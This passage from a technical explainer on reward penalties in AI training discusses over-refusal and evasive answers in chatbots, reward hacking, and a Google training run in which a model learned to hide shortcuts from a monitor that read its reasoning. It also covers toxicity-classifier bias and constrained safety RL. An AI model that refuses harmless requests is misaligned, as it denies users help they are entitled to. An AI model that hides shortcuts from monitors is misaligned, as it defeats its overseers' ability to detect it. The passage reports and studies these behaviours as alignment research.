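The formula uses the direction from baseline to goal, much as the subtraction uses g − n, but it measures the distance to g. No x can score above 1, and x = g always scores 1. If the baseline's similarity to the goal is 0.8 and α = 1, the baseline scores 0.80 and the direction that scored highest under subtraction scores 0.77. Overshooting the goal now lowers the reward. But at α = 1, any image whose position along the line matches the goal's also scores 1, however much it differs from the goal in other ways. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, g is the only optimum.

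Rocamonde and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill. For most values of α, agents always solved the pole problem and a version of the hill problem with realistic textures. Training failed with the original, schematic drawing of the hill. They also used CLIP rewards to train a simulated humanoid from one-sentence descriptions, and it learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. One of the researchers judged the attempts. These results show that CLIP can specify such goals, but they include no comparison between the regularized reward and a subtracted one.

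Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, instead stop paying once the goal is clear enough. They compare an image with the goal and with a set of other descriptions, and convert the similarities into probabilities with the softmax function:

p = exp(cos(x, g)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(x, l)/τ)

The sum runs over all the descriptions l, including the goal, and τ controls how sharply the probabilities change with similarity. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

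The threshold, rather than the softmax, removes the reward for extra distance from n. With a single alternative n, the softmax becomes σ((cos(x, g) − cos(x, n))/τ), which rises with the same difference as the subtracted reward and has its maximum at the same x. In the example with cos(g, n) = 0.8, and with τ = 0.1, the goal gets p = 0.88 and the best x gets 0.998. A threshold of 0.8 gives both a reward of 1, so the extra distance adds nothing, but the true goal also gets no more reward than the distant x.

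Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find and move objects in a virtual house and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. Success on the real tasks rose with the CLIP reward, and they saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Their alternatives were other tasks in the same environment rather than dangers to avoid, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the method would handle an unwanted concept. Because every image below the threshold earns a reward of 0, an agent also gets no signal that it is getting closer. In the CARLA comparisons, versions of this reward and of goal-baseline regularization were among those that left the car almost stationary.

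### Negative prompts in image generators

Image generators have a similar problem with a different mechanism. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using a network that estimates which change would make the image more probable. Call that direction u, and call the direction for images of an unwanted concept uₙ. Ordinary guidance strengthens a prompt by pushing the image along the difference between the prompted and the unprompted direction. Negative prompting reverses the sign for the unwanted concept:

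guided direction = u − w(uₙ − u)

The guidance scale w sets the strength of the push. Users need such a push because image generators handle negation badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) reports that asking Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, for a nineteenth-century gentleman without a mustache almost always produces one with a mustache. The user can instead enter "a mustache" as a negative prompt.

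Ordinary guidance pulls an image toward the prompt most strongly when the image is far from it, since the image then needs the largest change. Reversing the sign makes guidance push hardest on images that are already far from the unwanted concept, even though there is nothing left to remove.

In terms of probability, negative prompting aims to sample images in proportion to

p(x) / p(n | x)^w,

where p(x) is the model's ordinary probability of image x and p(n | x) is the probability that the image shows the unwanted concept. This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with p(x) as the reference model and log p(n | x) as the penalty term. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the bonus for distance has no upper limit. The parallel concerns the formula only. Negative prompting steers a finished model while it generates an image, and no training on a reward takes place.

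With a negative prompt and no positive one, nothing specifies what should appear instead. The artist Steph Maj Swanson describes trying this in April 2022. By Swanson's account, a request for the opposite of Marlon Brando produced a skyline logo with garbled lettering. A request for the opposite of the logo then produced several images of the same devastated-looking older woman, whom Swanson named Loab. Swanson has not disclosed which software produced the images, so the story illustrates the problem but is not evidence about how any particular model behaves.

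Koulischer and colleagues replace the division with the probability that the concept is absent, and sample in proportion to p(x)(1 − p(n | x))^w. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

guided direction = u − w · [p/(1 − p)] · (uₙ − u), with p = p(n | x).

The new factor p/(1 − p) is 9 when the concept has a probability of 90%, 1 at 50% and about 0.02 at 2%, so the push away from the concept approaches zero as its probability does. With w = 1 and all else being equal, lowering p from 2% to 0.1% makes an image 20 times as likely under negative prompting, but only about 2% more likely under Dynamic Negative Guidance. Logits and probabilities in a reward differ in the same way.

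The method needs a running estimate of p. After each step, the program raises the estimate if the model of the unwanted concept predicted the new image better than the general model did, and lowers it if the general model did better. Koulischer and colleagues first tested this on an artificial one-dimensional distribution with several peaks, one of them forbidden. With the exact value of p, their method reproduced the remaining peaks correctly, while negative prompting failed. They caution that negative prompting may not fail as badly in higher dimensions.

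They then removed single classes from generators of handwritten digits and small photographs, and measured quality on 10,240 generated images. When few forbidden images remained, their method kept better image quality and a more even mix of the allowed classes than negative prompting did for all four classes of photographs they report.

Koulischer and colleagues tested negative prompting and its dynamic version on Stable Diffusion with five prompts, averaging over 32 images. For "English breakfast", both methods could remove an egg. When the negative prompt was an unrelated skyline, negative prompting still changed the picture, including a teacup, while the dynamic version left it almost unchanged. This is direct evidence that negative prompting keeps pushing an image away from a concept even when the concept is absent. The test was small, and it did not use an object classifier to check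 whether the unwanted items were gone.

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ContrastiveCFG*, point out a weakness in the dynamic method. If concepts overlap, p can stay low even when the unwanted one is present, and the push is then too weak. Their alternative multiplies the push by

2e^(−τd²) / (1 + e^(−τd²)),

where d is the distance between the model's noise predictions with and without the unwanted concept, and τ here sets how quickly the factor shrinks. The factor is 1 when the predictions agree and approaches zero as they move apart. It needs no estimate of p, but it also has no known formula for the distribution it samples from.

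The methods were tested on 100 pairs of similar classes from the image collection ImageNet, such as malamutes and Siberian huskies. For each pair, the model generated 100 images with guidance toward one class and away from the other. An external classifier was used to evaluate the results, and the overall score is the product of the other two scores.

| Method | Shows the wanted class | Avoids the unwanted class | Overall |
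|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 49.6% | 99.96% | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 83.1% | 98.9% | 82.1% |
| ContrastiveCFG | 91.0% | 99.3% | 90.4% |

Negative prompting was the best of the three methods at avoiding the unwanted class, huskies, but it missed the wanted class, malamutes, about half the time. The cosine example predicts this pattern for closely related concepts, although the mechanism differs. A developer who checked only for huskies would have chosen negative prompting without seeing that it produced the fewest malamutes.

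The differences were much smaller for ordinary text prompts. Chang and colleagues had a vision-language model judge whether each image followed the positive prompt and avoided the negative one. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.8% of ContrastiveCFG's images did both, compared with 74.8% for the dynamic method and 73.0% for negative prompting. With the larger SDXL model, ContrastiveCFG reached 81.2%, but negative prompting did better than the dynamic method, at 79.3% to 77.9%. So a push that fades once the concept is gone isn't enough to make a method better, because the push must also be strong enough while the concept is still there.

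## Penalties from toxicity and harm classifiers

A developer who wants a chatbot to stop insulting people can run a classifier on each answer and subtract its score from the reward. This makes insults rarer. But the classifier also scores polite answers differently depending on their topic, dialect, bluntness and whether they name a minority, so the subtraction also rewards the model for avoiding features that raise the score. Experiments from 2021 show that detoxified models got worse at minority dialects and topics. With later chatbots, the more common complaint is over-refusal (declining or evading harmless requests), and its causes are harder to separate.

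### What the score measures

Much of the research on toxic text uses Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit built for online comments. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that people would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that a text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is more severe. Harm classifiers apply the same idea to dangerous content, as does the cost model in Safe RLHF, a method of safety training.

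A classifier learns which features of a text correlate with people's judgments, and harmless texts can have those features too. Suppose 2% of the comments in its training data are toxic, but 10% of the comments with a certain identity word are, because abusive users target that group. The word then multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 5.4. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence applies that factor to friendly comments too, so a friendly comment that would score 1% without the word scores 5.2% with it.

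These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of a penalty. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, as in the earlier example with two harmless answers, the optimal policy favors the version without the word more than the reference model does, by a factor of 1.5 if c is the probability and about 20 million if c is the logit. Modern classifiers read words in context, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

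*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to two flaws in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those minorities appear unusually often in such comments.

### Detoxified models and minority language

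Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. They removed web pages that Perspective scored above a threshold from its training data. They sampled up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that a second classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They also used a small classifier to steer the model's internal activations as it generated text.

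All three methods reduced toxicity by the automatic measure. For 44% of harmless prompts, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The strictest data filter lowered that to 17%, and adding the output filter lowered it to 1%. Human raters also judged that the models had become less toxic.

After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". As toxic text disappears, the classifier's errors make up more of the remaining high scores, so further training against the same score would increasingly teach the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier mislabels. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lower scores would still mean less toxicity at that point.

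They also measured each model's loss, which is higher when a model finds a text less probable. The data filter raised the loss for every group they tested. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models predicted text about the women less well. The original model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group, but the loss on that text rose the most. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-Aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect they compared it with.

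The classifier's scores also differed between dialects in a way that human ratings did not. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the strictly filtered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a gap well within the margin of error. A policy trained to lower the Perspective score could therefore increase its reward by moving away from African-American English, without reducing toxicity in any way the raters could detect.

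However, the data filter removes pages rather than subtracting a penalty from a reward. Much like a hinge penalty, it treats all pages below the threshold alike. It did damage because the strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages. Removing the slope below the threshold doesn't help if the threshold is so low that many acceptable texts score above it.

Average loss can also hide a large change in what a model writes. Suppose an output filter accepts each text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives every text at least ε times its old probability, so for a text of n tokens, the loss per token rises by at most

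−ln(ε) / n.

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token. For comparison, the strictest data filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the pages least likely to be toxic. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that a small increase in loss does not prove that the bias is small.

Xu and colleagues came closer to varying a penalty. They detoxified GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in four ways and tested it on harmless tweets. Each tweet in African-American English had a counterpart in White-Aligned English, so the dialect changed while the meaning stayed roughly the same. One of the methods, GeDi, multiplies the probability of each possible next token by a factor:

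new probability ∝ old probability × p(nontoxic)^ω

GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for each possible next token by p(nontoxic)^ω and renormalizes. A smaller model estimates p(nontoxic), the probability that the text is nontoxic if it continues with that token. If the penalty term c is −log p(nontoxic), the resulting distribution has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with ω in place of λ/β. GeDi applies this weighting one token at a time and does not retrain the main model.

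The researchers varied ω and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. With ω at zero, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting they plotted, the ratio was almost 400. GeDi's push has the same form as the one in Dynamic Negative Guidance, the image method that stops pushing once an unwanted concept becomes improbable. That safeguard does little to protect a dialect if the classifier keeps rating it as likely to be toxic.

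Perplexity on tweets rose partly because the detoxification data came from comments on news sites, which differ from tweets. But crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' short continuations of African-American English prompts below GPT-2's on every measure of quality, most of all on staying on topic. They compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect.

One of the four methods left the model unchanged. It generated ten continuations and returned the one with the lowest toxicity score, even if all ten were harmless. Crowdworkers found its text somewhat less fluent than ordinary GPT-2 output. Selection was the only difference, so the drop in fluency came from choosing the lowest score. Here the hidden bonus affected the output without any training, although the test used only 100 prompts.

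### Evasive answers in Anthropic's early assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a different problem in chatbots trained with human feedback. Many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For instance, they recommended therapy if a user expressed the slightest displeasure.

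Anthropic trained a single reward model on two sets of human comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, rather than subtracting a separate harm score. Bai and colleagues conclude that the policies had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. A policy's replies to prompts written to provoke harmful answers scored near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its replies to ordinary requests scored well within the usual range. A stock refusal is easy to learn and gets a very good harmlessness score, whereas being more helpful requires skill.

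This fits the idea that training kept rewarding safety after the answers were safe enough, but the labels could also explain it. To explore how the models could fail, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the *more harmful* of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but contained little about how to answer a harmful request well. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, attributes the evasiveness to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful inputs. If so, the labels themselves favored evasion, and flattening the reward among safe answers would not have removed all of that preference.

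Both remedies that Anthropic tried had some success. Bai and colleagues report that using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem, but they give no figures for the improvement. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments based on written principles, and trained an assistant that explains its objections to harmful requests. The second result supports the explanation based on labels, but the new method also changed other parts of the training.

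The quality of the reward model also matters. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight in training, a reward model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%. They suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

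### Over-refusal in current models

Models still often refuse legitimate requests, but their refusal rates differ widely. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that posed the same task for increasingly risky targets. In one set, the first request asked for a protein that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, the second for one that binds to a protein from tuberculosis bacteria, and the third for one that binds to a bacterial toxin. The models' rates of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

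Refusing often did not make a model good at recognizing risk. Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how well its refusals distinguished levels of risk. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although it ranked seventh by number of refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

That score also has a weakness, because the risk level depends only on the target. A protein that binds to a toxin may well be an antidote, so refusing to design one is not clearly correct. A model could score well by reacting to the topic, which is also what causes problems in toxicity classifiers.

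Refusal rates are also weak evidence about training when a separate filter stands between the model and the user. Models reached through Anthropic's service had about 21 times the odds of refusing, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 78 times. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to the access path more than to the models' weights, because 99.8% of these refusals had the same reason code. Changing the standing instructions also barely affected the Anthropic models' refusal rates, while the rates of the other models in that test shifted by 27 to 87 percentage points.

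Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a filter. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin while it improves them. Two products with identical training can therefore refuse at different rates.

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, also tend to be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested models under 30 conditions and reports that they held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

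### Is the penalty to blame?

This pattern could come from a penalty that keeps falling among acceptable answers, preference labels that favor evasion, example refusals that the model learned to copy, or a classifier that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. The evidence for copied refusals is only correlational. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by von Recum and others in which the kinds of refusals in the training data strongly correlated with the finished models' safety behavior. They also cite OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts on which models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests, but all four explanations predict that result.

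A good test of whether the penalty's slope makes models overcautious would flatten the penalty among acceptable answers and leave everything else unchanged. Raising the penalty weight would be less informative, because it strengthens the effect of classifier errors along with the hidden bonus. Maura-Rivero and colleagues came close to the better test, in reverse, when they removed the flattening from their harmlessness score. Helpfulness improved slightly, which is weak evidence against the idea that the slope causes overcaution.

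In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) varied the data used to train the reward model. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's public comparison data, a third on only the helpfulness comparisons, a third on only the harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. They then tested the models on pairs of replies from XSTest, a collection of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording. Each pair contained an answer and a refusal, and the table shows how often the models scored the correct reply higher.

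| Training data | Harmless prompts (should answer) | Harmful prompts (should refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

The harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher in about 94% of the pairs where the user deserved an answer. If a developer used such a score as the safety term in a composite reward, the hidden bonus would favor refusing harmless questions. Whether the policy then refused would depend on the task reward, the weights and the reference model. Tanwar and Atanasova trained no policies, so their results show the direction of the incentive but not how a chatbot would respond to it. Their models were also small, and Bai and colleagues found that this conflict shrinks as models get larger.

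Tanwar and Atanasova also switched off the 10% of neurons that were most active on harmlessness data. The harmlessness-only models then got 27 percentage points better on the harmless prompts and 27 points worse on the harmful ones. This could mean that the same neurons drive refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts. But both results moved toward the 50% that guessing would produce, so switching off the neurons may simply have damaged the models.

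Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, changed how a reward combines several safety scores. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. The more evenly a rule's ratings spread across the scale, the worse the rule predicted which answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset. *ENCORE* therefore sets the weight of rule k in proportion to

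exp(−H_k / 2),

where H_k is the entropy of the rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread. The method reduces the influence of scores that vary a great deal without matching people's judgments, and such scores could produce large hidden bonuses. Spread alone doesn't make a score bad, however, since a rule can use its whole scale and still rank every pair correctly. Li and colleagues report better accuracy on a safety benchmark for reward models. They did not train a chatbot on the new reward, so its effect on over-refusal is unknown.

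Of these studies, only the GeDi experiment varied the strength of a penalty while keeping the rest of the method fixed, and it measured lost dialect coverage, not refusals. The refusal benchmarks compare finished products that differ in training data, reward and filters, so their results are consistent with a hidden bonus but do not test for one. For current chatbots, the evidence for mislabeled preferences and external filters is at least as good as the evidence for the slope of a penalty.

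### When the detector reads the model's reasoning

A lower score can also accompany more of the behavior the developer wanted to prevent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

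*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.

We can combine these figures into a rough estimate by assuming that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 at the start of training to 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, or only 10%, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

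The reward formula explains why this can happen. Imagine two solutions that take the same shortcut and earn the same task reward, where only one mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. The silent one scores higher by

λ(c_open − c_silent),

although the behavior is identical. Neither solution is acceptable, so this is not a hidden bonus as defined earlier, but the arithmetic is the same. A true hidden bonus could arise if a model considered a shortcut and rejected it. If the detector reacted to the mention, that honest solution would earn less than one whose reasoning never raised the possibility.

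Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, and it is more direct than any evidence available for over-refusal. It does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models can learn more shortcuts during training for other reasons. Dragan and Popa use this example to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

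## Safety constraints that let safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A developer who subtracts a harm score has to guess a good penalty weight λ, and in the earlier example about household cleaners, only weights between about 0.74 and 0.80 worked. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets a limit d on the policy's average harm score. The policy is trained to earn as much reward as it can within that limit, and the training program adjusts λ automatically. This adjustment can shrink the hidden bonus once the policy is well within the limit. But because the limit applies to an average, a policy can give some unsafe answers and still meet it if its other answers are safer than necessary.

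### How a limit becomes a penalty

Let J_r be the policy's average task reward and J_c its average cost. The aim is to maximize J_r subject to J_c ≤ d. The usual method combines the two into one score, the Lagrangian:

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here the penalty weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The program alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to raise L. The other, which moves more slowly, changes the multiplier:

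new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. λ grows when the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that a procedure of this kind converges to a policy within the limit, provided training cannot get stuck at a local minimum where the cost is above the limit.

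During a policy update, λ and d are fixed, so the constant λd has no effect and the policy trains on r − λc, the same composite reward as before. The limit d influences the policy only by changing λ. As long as λ is positive, lowering an answer's cost raises its composite reward, even if the average cost is already below the limit.

Tessler and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive penalty weights on six simulated robots whose motors were supposed to use less than 25% torque on average. Without a penalty, the robot HalfCheetah used 37.8% and earned a reward of 2,989.5. With the weight λ fixed at 0.1, torque fell to 13.9%, far below the limit, and the reward fell to −0.4. With an adaptive weight, torque ended at 26.7%, slightly over the limit, and the reward was 1,547.1.

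But an adaptive weight can also reduce the reward sharply. The robot Walker2d met the limit without any penalty, at 24.6% torque and a reward of 3,364.1, but with the adaptive weight it ended at 25.2% torque and a reward of only 591.6. Torque may have exceeded the limit earlier in training and raised λ, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

### Why a shrinking multiplier is not enough

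Defenders of the Lagrangian usually argue that the hidden bonus disappears when the policy would stay within the limit without a penalty. At the optimum, λ(J_c − d) = 0, so either the average cost J_c equals the limit d or λ is zero. A policy whose average cost is below the limit should therefore end up with no penalty. This is an advantage over a fixed weight, but the argument applies only once training has reached the optimum.

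In practice λ lags behind the policy. As a result, according to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), the policy behaves unsafely while λ is still small and too cautiously once λ has grown large. Their method adds a correction that acts only above the limit, which speeds up the return to safety. It keeps the ordinary λ term, so below the limit the policy still gains from lower costs until λ reaches zero.

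The multiplier also relaxes at the right time only if the cost scores have the right average. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that read text and images, with one limit on the rate of harmful answers and another on the rate of refusals. If a scorer overstates a rate by b, training pushes the true rate toward the limit minus b. One scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so with a limit of 10%, for example, the true rate would have to fall to an impossible −6% before the multiplier could relax. In the experiment, the refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0 although only 2% of answers were unwarranted refusals. On new prompts, 7.6% of answers were harmful, only slightly below the 8.9% with ordinary GRPO.

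Even with a perfect scorer and no lag, λ stays positive when the limit binds. In an invented example, half of all prompts are harmless and half are dangerous, the limit is zero, and a negative cost means a safe answer.

| Prompt | Answer | Task reward r | Cost c | r − λc at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Full | 0.90 | −2 | 1.00 |
| Harmless | Evasive | 0.60 | −8 | 1.00 |
| Dangerous | Harmful | 1.00 | +5 | 0.75 |
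| Dangerous | Refusal | 0.20 | −5 | 0.45 |

A policy that always gives the full answer and the harmful answer would have an average cost of 1.5, which exceeds the limit. The best policy within the limit always gives the harmful answer and evades the harmless question half the time. Its average cost is −5 on the harmless prompts and +5 on the dangerous ones, so its overall average is zero.

Evasion gives up 0.05 of task reward for each unit of cost it saves, and the harmful answer gains 0.08 for each unit it uses, so doing both raises total task reward. The multiplier λ settles at 0.05, where the hidden bonus for evasion exactly offsets the lost helpfulness. The policy is then too cautious on one prompt and dangerous on the other, even though training has correctly solved the problem as stated. If only costs above zero counted, evasion would get no bonus, and any λ above 0.16 would make refusal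 the better answer to the dangerous prompt.

### The signed cost in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to chatbots. Their annotators labeled each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and labels together trained a cost model by minimizing

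−log σ(c_w − c_l) − log σ(s_w c_w) − log σ(s_l c_l).

Here w is the more harmful answer of the pair and l is the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above the cost of the less harmful one. The label terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it, so zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe.

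The result is a signed penalty. For a safe answer, the label term keeps improving as the cost falls, with no natural stopping point, much like the logits discussed earlier. The first term also ranks safe answers against each other, so the cost varies among acceptable outputs by design. (In the second and third rounds of training, a small additional term discouraged extreme scores.)

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A stricter limit leaves less room for unsafe answers, but the policy can also meet it by lowering the cost of answers that are already safe.

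Their rule for the multiplier differs from the usual one:

new λ = λ × exp(αλ(J_c − d)), where α is a step size.

This keeps λ above zero, and λ shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. In the first round, λ starts at 1 and α is 0.01. If the average cost stayed 10 below the limit, the ordinary rule with the same step size would reduce λ to zero in 10 updates, while the *Safe RLHF* rule would leave it at about 0.49 after 10 updates and 0.09 after 100. The bonus for lower costs therefore shrinks but never reaches zero.

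Annotators judged that Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. Three rounds of training with this method reduced the rate to 2.45% and also improved human ratings of helpfulness. Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive version, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is good evidence for adjusting λ during training. However, every version used the same kind of signed average, so the comparison cannot show the effect of the averaging.

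### RePO and safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, gave the name "safety compensation" to the problem with averaging costs, in which very safe answers to some prompts offset unsafe answers to others. Their example has two answers with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the pair satisfies a limit of zero although one answer is unsafe. The ordinary update would then lower λ and reduce the penalty on the unsafe answer. A limit of −3 would rule out this pair but still allow a pair with costs of −11 and +5.

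Their remedy, RePO, applies a hinge penalty to each answer before averaging:

maximize the average of r − λ max(0, c), minus β times the KL divergence

None of the hinge terms can be negative, so their average is zero only if every answer has a cost of zero or less. A safe answer can no longer offset an unsafe one, because a cost of −10 and a cost of −1 both give a hinge term of zero.

Advantages are relative, so an answer with a negative cost advantage can still be unsafe. RePO therefore splits each batch by cost rather than by cost advantage. For answers with a cost of zero or less, it trains on helpfulness alone. For the rest, it trains on helpfulness minus λ times the cost advantage, and divides the result by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale.

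The signed cost still has some influence through the baseline, which is a second network's prediction of the ordinary cost and can be negative. If answers to a prompt usually have a cost of −13, an unsafe answer with a cost of 5 is 18 above the baseline, and the update pushes its probability down much harder than if the usual cost were zero. As the policy gets safer, the updates therefore push harder against the remaining unsafe answers, which would not happen with the formula alone.

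The weight also behaves differently:

new λ = min(λ + α × average of max(0, c), λ_max)

λ can only rise or stay the same, because an average of hinge terms is never below zero and so never leaves slack that would justify lowering λ. A high λ has no effect once every answer is safe, because it then multiplies zero. But if the cost model mistakes a harmless answer for an unsafe one, the penalty on that answer is multiplied by the full accumulated λ.

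A rising weight is useful because developers rarely know how large a hinge penalty has to be. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) penalized a heating controller only for temperatures outside a comfort band. Above a certain weight, the penalty gave the same result as a strict rule, but that weight depended on the building. A weight that matched the rule on the training buildings scored 3.9% worse than the rule on 48 new buildings.

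### What the RePO results support

The preprint by Peng and colleagues compares RePO with *Safe RLHF* on two small models. The change in helpfulness is the change in the average score the reward model gives. An answer counts as safe if the cost model gives it a cost of zero or less.

| Model | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
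| with *Safe RLHF* | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B before | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| with *Safe RLHF* | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

*Safe RLHF* left 9.42% of Alpaca-7B's answers unsafe, even though the average cost across all answers was far below zero. If the unsafe answers averaged +10, the safe ones averaged about −14.8. With scores like these, a policy could answer unsafely about 60% of the time and still satisfy a limit of zero on the average cost, so that average is a poor measure of how many answers are unsafe.

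In the last steps of repeated training runs on Alpaca-7B, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under *Safe RLHF*, compared with only a few under RePO.

The results are much weaker evidence that the hidden bonus made the model too cautious. If the bonus were why safe answers scored so low, removing it should have brought their costs back toward zero, but the mean cost fell further. Some of that fall comes from having fewer unsafe answers. But if unsafe answers averaged +10 under both methods, the average for safe answers was about −14.8 under both for Alpaca-7B, and for Llama it fell from about −12.0 with *Safe RLHF* to −14.5 with RePO. A likely reason is that the cost model sorts answers into two separate clusters, as Dai and colleagues observed, so an answer that crosses the boundary tends to land far on the safe side with or without a bonus.

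The gain in helpfulness fits the idea of excess caution, because RePO trains safe answers on helpfulness alone. But Peng and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, and a higher score from a reward model could have other causes.

They present the comparison as a test of the hinge alone, but other things differed too. For Alpaca-7B, they used the model Dai and colleagues released after the first of their three rounds, which had its own training settings. They trained both Llama models themselves, but used a learning rate for RePO that was 2.5 times the one for *Safe RLHF*.

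The scores also favor any method that exploits the cost model's mistakes, because the same reward and cost models supplied the training signal and graded the answers. GPT-4o provides a more independent check, on a mostly different set of prompts. It rated far fewer answers safe, but RePO still led the other method by more than 20 percentage points on both language models. The safety gain is therefore unlikely to be only an artifact of the cost model.

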